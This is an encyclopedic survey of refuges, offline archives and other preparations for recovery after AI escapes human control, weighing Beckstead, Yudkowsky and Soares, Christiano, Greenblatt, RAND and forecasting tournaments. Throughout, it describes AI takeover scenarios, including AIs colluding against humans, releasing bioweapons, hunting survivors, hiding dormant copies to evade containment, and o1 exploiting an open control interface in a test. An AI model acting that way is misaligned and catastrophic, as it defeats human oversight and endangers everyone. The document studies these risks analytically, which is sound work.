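# Refuges, knowledge archives and other preparations for recovery after losing control of AI

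## What preparing for recovery means

Preparing for recovery means taking steps now so that people could rebuild a society after AI systems had escaped human control and done great damage. The usual proposals are isolated shelters, offline stores of technical knowledge, machinery that stays off computer networks, and groups of people who practise the skills needed for rebuilding. Few researchers have studied these measures with AI in mind. Most of what they know comes from work on nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and other disasters, none of which would search for survivors as AI systems might.

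### Loss of control, survival and recovery

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the definition of loss of control most relevant to recovery. In a loss of control, one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control", and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is and how bad it would be. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

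*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" differently from cases where it is "impossible". In the first case, people need a plan to contain the AI by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centres, networks or electric power. They then need a way to eliminate it for good and a plan for recovering from the damage. In the second case, Gruetzemacher sees no role for a recovery plan and would put the effort into preventing such situations. However, people living through the event might be unable to tell which case they were in, and an AI that nobody could stop might still break down later on its own.

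A loss of control also need not look like a disaster. The Safety Report's analysis focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a definition that also includes passive loss, in which people gradually hand over control. Nobody would know when to enter a shelter during a slow handover. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015) similarly set aside slow cultural decline and totalitarian rule because refuges could do little about them. Other preparations might still help in the passive case, since one of the dangers Gruetzemacher lists is that people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills they would need without it.

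Prevention covers everything meant to stop a loss of control, such as training AI systems to behave as intended, testing them and limiting what they can reach. Preparing for recovery means assuming that prevention has failed and aiming for more than survival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from two other permanent losses. In an irreversible collapse, people may remain alive but have permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, they may even live in material comfort, but they have no influence over the long-term course of events and no realistic way to regain it.

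Most proposals therefore aim for a partial recovery, in which some people survive and regain a self-governing, technically capable society, though much is permanently lost. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a recovered civilisation need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies. The standard is still demanding. If a few hundred people survived by fishing on a remote island, their descendants might need thousands of years to meet it.

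### Four kinds of preparation

A refuge is a place designed to survive a global catastrophe and help with recovery afterwards. Ordinary bomb shelters are meant only to keep people alive through an attack. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2014) described a typical refuge as an underground shelter for about 150 people, far from any city, with its own power and food. Places or vessels that isolate people for other reasons can also serve as refuges. Beckstead's example is an American nuclear submarine, which carries more than 100 people and can stay under water for over 90 days.

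Knowledge archives are stores of technical information that survivors could read without networks and use to rebuild. Lewis Dartnell's 2014 book *The Knowledge* is a small example. It sets out the minimum people would need to know to reconstruct an industrial civilisation, from farming and medicine to power generation. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a modelling study of how civilisations collapse and recover, treats such "recovery kits" as a form of insurance that could raise the share of its capacity that a civilisation recovers. The study also notes that survivors might never find the kit or might take a long time to understand it.

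An industrial reserve is a stock of machines, spare parts and materials kept disconnected from networks, so that production could restart without the systems an AI might control. Jebari would stock a refuge with solar cells, hydroponic equipment and additive manufacturing machines (3D printers), so that its occupants could start a small industry when they came out. Jebari chose this equipment because earlier generations have already used up the coal and oil that were easiest to extract. For use after a loss of control, the same equipment would also have to be air-gapped, with no wired or wireless connection to outside networks, and able to run without software updates or remote licences.

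Trained people are another form of preparation. In a 2008 book chapter that Beckstead quotes at length, the economist Robin Hanson proposed putting real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers into a refuge, with the tools they already use. He reasoned that a hundred people could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so their machines would soon break and their books would describe things they could not do. The value of an archive or a workshop therefore depends heavily on how many people survive to use it.

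### Where the refuge proposal came from

Hanson argued that in some disasters, where people differ greatly in their ability to resist, the number left alive could fall just above or just below the minimum that humanity needs to continue. A refuge that kept a small group alive through the destruction, the social collapse after it and the transition to whatever came next might keep the number above that minimum. According to Jebari, Hanson also suggested selling rights to a place in the refuge, because their price would show how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

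Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) drew on an early version of Hanson's argument and added the ethical argument that even a very small reduction in the chance of extinction could have a high expected value, because every future human life depends on humanity surviving. Matheny knew of bunkers for government leaders and of plans for seed vaults, but of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity against a range of threats. He suggested that 100 occupants might be enough, since fewer than 100 founders had populated the Americas and Polynesia. They would take thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, which Matheny called "a small setback compared to extinction".

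Jebari came closest to an actual design. The proposal starts from engineering safety, in which designers assume that a complex system will fail in some way they did not foresee, and add independent barriers so that one failure does not bring down everything. A sealed population would be such a barrier for the human species. The shelter would always be occupied, because anyone who arrived after a pandemic had begun might carry the infection in. States would draft the occupants by lot for "shelter service" of about a year, much as courts call up jurors, and a small permanent staff of engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would live alongside them. A compact nuclear reactor would supply power for decades. The occupants could seal the doors from inside, and the location would be a state secret.

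Keeping the refuge permanently occupied makes sense for AI too, since a loss of control might also come without warning. Other parts of the design are poorly suited to AI. Jebari suggested that a steep fall in the global stock index might lock the doors automatically, but an AI that controlled the networks carrying that signal could suppress or fake it. Jebari meant secrecy to protect the refuge from infected or desperate crowds, but an AI with access to satellite images and purchase records might be far better than they are at finding it.

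### Beckstead's three conditions

Beckstead, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, took the proposals of Hanson, Matheny and Jebari together and asked in which catastrophes a refuge would make a difference. Building one, on this analysis, is a bet that three things will all turn out to be true:

- a global catastrophe happens;
- the people in the refuge survive its initial phase;
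- those people have advantages that let them help civilisation recover, when others outside could not have done it without them.

If any of these requirements isn't met, the refuge loses its special justification. The requirement about helping others recover is easy to overlook, but much of Beckstead's argument depends on it. Even if everyone in a shelter survives, the shelter adds little if millions of capable people also survive elsewhere.

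Beckstead then reviewed the catastrophes other writers had proposed. Overkill catastrophes are so destructive or hostile that people in refuges would die too. Underkill catastrophes, such as even the largest earthquakes and hurricanes, leave enough people and resources for recovery without refuges. Many of the remaining cases were also poor ones for refuges. Long-term damage to the environment would outlast any stay underground. In a global food crisis or a social collapse, a refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's surviving people, food and skills, so its advantage would have to come from isolation or from having people already organised and supplied in one place. Beckstead found two scenarios in which the occupants might conceivably be the only survivors, a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt, and doubted both.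 The paper ends with a conjecture that other measures would help more, including conventional work on biosecurity and nuclear security and adding to the world's general stock of food, skills and equipment.

Beckstead put runaway AI under overkill, next to alien invasion, arguing in one sentence that such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". That is reasonable for an AI set on killing everyone, and enough for a survey of more than a dozen hazards. But Beckstead assumed that the AI would be hostile and treated runaway AI as a single event with only one possible outcome. Beckstead also considered only one catastrophe at a time. Gruetzemacher points out that the extreme AI scenarios commonly rely on some further technology, such as an engineered pathogen, which is one of the two cases where Beckstead thought a refuge might conceivably matter.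 People in a refuge that kept out the pathogen would still have to cope with whatever the AI did next.

Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, accept that prevention comes first and call refuges a "plan B". Against scepticism like Beckstead's, they argue that even a one per cent improvement in the chance of survival deserves attention, particularly while nobody has a working solution to the largest risks, including unsafe AI. They also report a later remark by Jebari that refuges could pass on culture and serve as gathering points even if many people survived elsewhere.

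### What different outcomes leave to recover

Whether Beckstead's classification holds depends on what the AI does after humans lose control and on what, if anything, stops it. What survives differs greatly across four outcomes.

If the AI hunts survivors, Beckstead's judgement looks right, or nearly so. A refuge would have to stay hidden for as long as the search lasted, and an archive or workshop would be useless if nobody were left to use it. Preparation could matter only if the search were incomplete or ended.

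**An AI that ignores survivors.** Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might decide that seeking out small, remote groups that posed no immediate risk would take too many resources, though they add that this calculation could change. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which it does. The survivors of a war live pleasantly under AI rule until the economy no longer needs human workers, and the AI systems then begin to harvest the biosphere, including humans, for material and fuel. Food, seeds and practical skills could keep people alive under an indifferent AI. Partial recovery seems much less plausible, because a society that regained its technical capability would give the AI a reason to notice it.

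**An AI might fail, or people might stop it, after it has done great damage.** Turchin and Green imagine a large army of military drones that receives a wrong command or catches a computer virus and attacks people indiscriminately. Islanders without robots of their own might outlast the drones, which would run out of batteries, fuel or ammunition. All four kinds of preparation could help in such a world. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI under containment could leave dormant copies of itself on consumer devices and restart when the networks came back. Industrial reserves would be particularly useful against this risk, because survivors with machines that had never been online could begin rebuilding without switching the old infrastructure back on. Whether they would also need a refuge depends on how many people are left outside. If many millions were alive, the case would be closer to underkill,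 and spare parts and manuals would probably do more good than a sealed bunker.

**A society broken by its own emergency shutdown.** The most drastic containment measure that Gruetzemacher considers is to turn off electric power and industrial production across whole regions, which would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medicine, food and water. The shutdown itself, rather than the AI, would then cause most of the harm. Survivors would not have to hide from an AI, so evidence from other infrastructure disasters applies fairly directly. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, covers large cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses, though not loss of control to AI. In that review, the features that most often helped were geographic isolation, self-sufficiency (above all in food), good government and decentralised systems. The case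 for preparation is strongest in this scenario, but the preparations resemble national emergency planning more than a hidden shelter. They include food reserves, ways to restart a power grid, instructions on paper and people who know how to follow them.

More than one of these outcomes can occur. An indifferent AI may turn hostile, and a shutdown may come only after the AI has done a lot of direct damage.

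There are four views about what to do. One is that refuges are futile, because an AI able to take control of the world could also find and kill the people inside. Another is that some people would survive and that preparation could help them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports that forecasters who doubt that AI would cause extinction often argue that killing nearly every human is extremely hard. A third view, held by Gruetzemacher, is that recovery plans support a forceful response, since leaders who expect society to survive a shutdown will be more willing to order one. The fourth is that the money should be spent on prevention, because no recovery could restore most of what a loss of control would destroy.

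## The view that no shelter would outlast a hostile AI

The most pessimistic of these views assumes that an AI has already won, usually a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the best-known version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that most likely "the AI consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end" and wipes out humanity in the process. They don't claim to be certain, and they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

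Lawfare's review of the book says Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The case against refuges assumes it would. Beckstead made that case in one sentence, when classing runaway AI as "overkill". The full case combines three claims: the AI would hunt survivors, its industry would kill them even if it didn't hunt them, and anyone who survived both would never regain control. Each claim relies on different assumptions about the AI, so a person can reject one and still accept the others.

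### An AI that hunts survivors

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that even an AI with no feelings about humanity would have a reason to get rid of it. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that rival would be a threat even if the people themselves might not be. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than securing everything the AI owns against a rival, or monitoring people who are trying hard to avoid it.

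This reasoning applies most strongly to the best-equipped refuges. An underground shelter with engineers, a technical library and machine tools would preserve far more of the abilities that Soares expects an AI to worry about than a fishing village would.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how such a hunt might end. In its "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI that shows signs of working against it. That AI's successor and a Chinese rival AI secretly agree to work together against humans, and a joint system, Consensus-1, replaces both. By early 2030 robots have filled the special industrial zones and large parts of the ocean, and factories and solar panels then spread over the prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and triggers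 them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

*AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence. It gives the survivors half a sentence and doesn't explain how a drone would find a submerged submarine or get through a sealed door. It presents the story as a best guess at one of many possible futures, and compares predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario lets the leading AI grow stronger while everyone else's defences don't improve. The most useful detail for judging refuges is that Consensus-1 doesn't attack until its machines occupy many of the remote places where people might hide.

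Soares assumes that the AI would think survivors worth the trouble of hunting down. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares in the comments, doubts that a very powerful AI would. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote less than a trillionth of its resources to security and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter estimates that running several superintelligent guards for every living person would take little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. A weaker AI would have more to fear from survivors, but it would also be worse at finding them. Still, a very powerful AI could hunt survivors as easily as it could guard them, so having no need to kill them would not in itself give it a reason to spare them.

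### Industry that makes the planet uninhabitable

An AI might kill everyone in a refuge without ever looking for it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

The argument begins with how fast an economy run by robots could grow. Today the supply of workers limits how fast an economy can expand. If robots did all the work, including building more robots, the limit would be how quickly machines and factories could copy themselves. *AI 2027* gives the example of car plants, which produce about their own weight in cars within a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays, makes a more careful estimate from US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the same kind of tables and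 finds that physical output would double about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, also estimate a doubling time of about a year with present-day technology, and think that very small machines might eventually reduce it to days or weeks. Most economists, however, think AI will add at most a few percentage points to growth.

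Suppose a robot economy starts out using 20 terawatts of power, about as much as humanity uses today, and doubles its power use every year. After *n* years it uses 20 × 2ⁿ terawatts.

| Years | Power used | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 5,000 terawatts | Solar panels of 20 per cent efficiency would cover nearly all land on Earth |
| 10 | about 20,000 terawatts | Waste heat from fusion or other non-solar power would warm the planet by about 11 °C |
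| 13 | about 160,000 terawatts | Waste heat would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and warm the planet by nearly 70 °C |

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so another 20,000 terawatts from machines would increase what it must radiate by about 17 per cent. Its absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it radiates, so it would warm by about 4 per cent, or 11 °C. This ignores feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would make the warming worse. Solar panels on the ground add little heat of their own, but they take the land and light that crops need.

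How soon the economy reaches each row of the table depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. The physicist Tom Murphy, whose calculation Vinding reports in *The future of growth*, assumed that energy use would grow by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, the economy in the table would take about 240 years to reach the first row, instead of eight.

People underground could escape the heat for a while, but they could never come out. The extinction story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book goes much further. In The Spectator's summary, solar cells darken the sky, small fusion generators copy themselves every hour and the oceans boil. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* adds that an AI might take planets apart for raw materials, or chill the Earth to make computing more efficient. Heat would hamper the machines too, and might push industry into space before the Earth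 reached the conditions in the table's last row. But machines can tolerate a far wider range of climates than people can.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not decide it had enough and leave the Earth its sunlight. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for that sunlight would reduce the energy it collected by about one part in two billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to pay. Yudkowsky also expects companies to replace any AI that settled for a little, because a more driven one would earn them more money.

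Yudkowsky's example of such drive is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 had to break into had failed to start. The model found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret text. That is impressive persistence, but o1 was pursuing a small, well-defined goal, so the test is weak evidence that an AI would want to use all the sunlight.

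Christiano agrees that an AI would give up very little by sparing people, but draws the opposite conclusion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, and killing everyone might gain it somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Even a very slight preference for human survival would then be enough for it to spare people. Soares replies that making an AI care slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully safe. They disagree about the psychology of minds that don't yet exist, and nobody has good evidence on it. If Christiano is right, the AI has little reason to ruin the planet, and people who leave refuges would find it habitable.

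### Few deaths or nearly everyone

The researcher John Clark Levin argues that an AI is unlikely to stop partway through killing humanity. Levin gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 per cent of people. He gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living under total control as if in a zoo, and an 8 per cent chance of something in between. If an AI does take over, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

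Levin argues that people who saw the AI's industry heating the oceans would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a strong reason to exterminate them. Levin also thinks that human defences would fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down in an epidemic until they run out of room, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses. Finally, today's AI systems often defy people when they have lapsed into an irrational or malicious persona, and Levin suspects that a superintelligence in such a state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. Christiano's calculation of how few resources it would take to spare people would then be irrelevant.

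Levin argues that middling outcomes are rare by analogy with airliner accidents. Most of these kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle would kill only half the passengers. But airliner statistics come from many real crashes, and there are no such records for AI takeovers. The forecast also has no separate category for the outcome that refuges are designed for, in which more than 99 per cent of people die and a few survive in freedom. Even by Levin's own estimates, middling outcomes make up more than a fifth of the cases where over 1 per cent of people die. Ryan Greenblatt, to whom Levin was replying, thinks they are considerably more likely than Levin does.

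### Survivors who could never regain control

If a group did survive all this on a planet that people could still inhabit, they would share it with an AI that had far better technology and vastly more industry. An archive could teach them how to make steel, but it couldn't help them catch up with an opponent already building robots by the million. Rebuilding would also draw the AI's attention, so a refuge could save lives without leading to even a partial recovery.

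Soares acknowledges an outcome like this, in which humanity is "shackled forever to a low tech level", but considers it unlikely. One commenter thinks people could keep advanced technology too, because allowing it would be such a small sacrifice for the AI. People would have that technology only for as long as the AI permitted it.

This is the hardest of the three claims to answer because it assumes so little about the AI. The AI only has to keep running, stay ahead of humans and refuse to hand power back. It needn't hunt anyone or want endless growth. Surveillance that takes few resources strengthens this claim, though it weakens the case that an AI would kill survivors.

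### Rival AIs and human workers

An AI can keep control permanently only if no other AI takes it away. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems avoid war by merging. In a scenario from *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, they fight instead and destroy each other within hours. Nearly all advanced technology stops working, and people are left living as they did in the seventeenth century. Archives and offline workshops would be extremely valuable in that world. But Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover, because each side might seize whatever people need to survive in order to win.

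The AI must also be able to do without people, but today's systems depend on miners, electricians and chip-factory technicians to keep running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could maintain and expand their own hardware after every human had died. Cotra guesses that maintaining and expanding the hardware currently takes the labour of tens of millions of people, and thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives a median of 50 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

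Lee's doubts are mostly about robots that break down and about jobs scattered across the world, such as repairs at a particular mine in Chile. *The AI Industrial Explosion* is more optimistic about automation, finding that only a third of the tasks in a self-copying economy need movement and manual skill, and that an AI able to do all remote work could probably learn to operate the necessary robots. But maintenance and repair are among the hardest jobs to automate, and an AI could not put them off for long.

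An AI that understood that it depended on human workers might keep millions of them alive, and most survivors would then live under its rule rather than in refuges. Or an AI might attack too early. AI Impacts says an AI that kills everyone before it can run its own supply chain risks "murder-suicide". It could manage without new chips at first if it kept enough power stations and robots working until it could make them. If it misjudged its ability to do this, its machines would begin to fail while people in a well-supplied refuge were still alive.

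The case for refuges is strongest if a hostile AI could not sustain itself. If it broke down before it had ruined the planet and before the refuge ran out of supplies, the survivors could rebuild, whereas a milder AI might let people live but keep them powerless for good.

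## The view that some people would survive and could be helped

Killing everyone is far harder than killing most people, and the case for preparing starts from this difference. People live in deserts, in mountain villages and on thousands of small islands, and some of them need very little from the rest of the world. Supporters of preparing can accept that an AI might take over and that billions of people might die. They claim only that some people would probably survive, and that shelter, supplies or knowledge could then affect what happened to them.

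### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, tested part of this claim. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation that left some people alive did not count as extinction.

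Vermeer and colleagues examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate as possible causes of human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, Vermeer expects some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold years afterwards.

Disease came closer. Suppose a disease killed 99.99 per cent of a world population of 8 billion:

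8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000 survivors

A disease would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of people to leave only 5,000 alive. Each nine added to the death rate cuts the number of survivors by a factor of ten. Vermeer thinks engineered diseases could come close to killing everyone they infected. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they heard about the outbreak, because an AI would have to reach them too. RAND's researchers couldn't tell whether engineered disease was a likely route to extinction, but they didn't rule it out.

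Isolation would not help against the third threat. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers called this a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute to such a scenario. RAND's result therefore supports using remote refuges to survive disease, but gives little reason to think they would protect people from extreme warming.

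RAND also concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- an objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

The last of these matters most for people in refuges. An AI would have to hunt down isolated groups after society had begun to collapse, while it was losing the workers who keep its power stations and data centres running.

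The requirement for a deliberate objective is more doubtful. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, whereas Soares expects people to die as a side effect of an AI's industry. RAND's three threats don't include a robot economy that serves some other end but ruins the planet, so the study doesn't address his scenario. The Existential Risk Observatory similarly complains in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods.

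The Observatory also thinks RAND used the wrong threshold. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of its population. An AI might take control by killing a similarly small share of people and then, if it wished, get rid of everyone else over centuries. This is a good reply to anyone who finds RAND's conclusion reassuring about the long run, but it is weaker if the AI breaks down or people stop it before it has finished.

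### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events a year or two ahead. The others were experts, including about 30 on AI. They debated in teams and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. On long-range questions, the organisers paid people for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody would be alive to collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction.

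The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Extinction therefore included cases where a few thousand people survived in refuges. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for 2100. The last column of the table divides each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast.

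| Forecasters and cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one person believed. Still, both groups seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe would usually leave more than 5,000 people alive, while Levin's forecast is much more pessimistic.

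Superforecasters' estimates imply that an AI catastrophe is roughly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggests this may be because an AI can deliberately hunt down survivors. Evidence about nuclear war will therefore tend to overstate people's chances of surviving an AI catastrophe, even if the sceptics' estimates are right.

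Participants who expected survivors relied heavily on the fact that some people live in remote places. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, or might make the Earth uninhabitable by cooling it.

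The extinction forecasts are low partly because many participants doubted that AI would become very powerful. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent.

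Those doubts look much weaker now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers compared forecasts with results on four tests of AI ability. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7 per cent chance, and the experts had given them 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance. Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that forecasters kept underestimating AI progress over the following period. Superforecasters did so by the widest margin, while AI experts did better.

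The institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so the experts' accuracy on short-run questions is little evidence that they were right about extinction. The expert sample also had problems. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody in his group with substantial expertise in machine learning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of argument.

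Newer forecasts give similar chances of an AI catastrophe. In the institute's survey of May and June 2026, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of one by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and 2 per cent if it progressed slowly. The institute also asks leading AI models for forecasts, and their median in September 2026 was 12.3 per cent, according to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Both exercises use the 10 per cent threshold, so these figures are of very little use for estimating how many people would be left.

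### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover

The forecasts for 2100 combine the chance of a takeover with the chance of surviving one. Ryan Greenblatt estimates the second separately in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have already seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of all people would then die in expectation, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25 per cent. Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, but he gives his intermediate numbers, so readers can see what the estimate depends on.

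Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that it would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. But like Christiano, he thinks sparing people would cost so little that even a slight motive could be enough. An AI might acquire one in training, or might want to please others who cared about humans, such as aliens it expected to meet and trade with. His reasoning goes as follows:

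1. The chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive is about 85 per cent.
2. The chance that a slight motive would not be enough is about 20 per cent, for example because the AIs are impatient or are racing each other. That gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly a 70 per cent chance that people are spared.
3. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the motive is much stronger, which brings the 20 per cent down to about 15. The result becomes 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72.
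4. Some AIs might not want rapid expansion at all, which helps a little more. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt then adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction from AIs that actively want to kill people, and 5 per cent from the takeover itself, since killing many people might help an AI win or keep power. The three add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die. Expected deaths are therefore 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51 per cent of people.

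Greenblatt's result depends mostly on the first number, the 85 per cent chance that AIs would care at least a little. One commenter on the notes puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With 12 per cent in place of 85, and everything else the same, the chance that a slight motive saves people from industrial expansion falls from 72 per cent to about 10. Christiano and Soares disagree about this same question, and Greenblatt's arithmetic doesn't settle it.

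Greenblatt's view that some people would survive is also a poor argument for refuges, because most of the survivors would live only because the AIs chose to spare them, whether or not anyone had built a shelter. An AI with only a faint preference for human survival might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter of its own. People would have lost power over their future in any case, and Greenblatt expects that future to be much worse. He therefore thinks people should act much the same now whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

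Preparation is more useful during the takeover itself. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to secure power without doing so, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many. He notes that measures that can't prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce these deaths. Stored food, protection against disease and working local services would all be measures of this kind.

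### Making a clean kill harder

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin argues that technologies already under development would make that scenario's silent, near-total epidemic much less likely. By his rough figures, better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5), which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Constant monitoring of the air for unfamiliar viruses would also make a silent epidemic hard to hide.

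He doesn't expect people to come through such an attack unharmed. But he thinks an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part.

Buterin says these defences can protect whole populations only if three conditions hold. Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them, and it must not have so much influence over public information that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He thinks people can meet these conditions if other capable AIs work on the defenders' side, but he accepts that defence is unrealistic once one actor is very far ahead.

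That concession limits the argument considerably. The AI in *AI 2027* attacks so late that a partly failed attack would do it little harm, so the risk of partial failure would hardly deter it. Buterin's measures would have to be in place well before then, and they would do the most good in ordinary homes and offices. A refuge could use the same filters and tests, but if Buterin is right, far more people would survive outside refuges than inside them.

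### How many survivors are enough

Estimates of the smallest number of people who could carry on the species range from about 100 (Hanson) to "a few thousand" (Vermeer). In a study of whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, Luisa Rodriguez uses a minimum viable population (the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth) of 100 to 1,000, provided the sexes are reasonably balanced.

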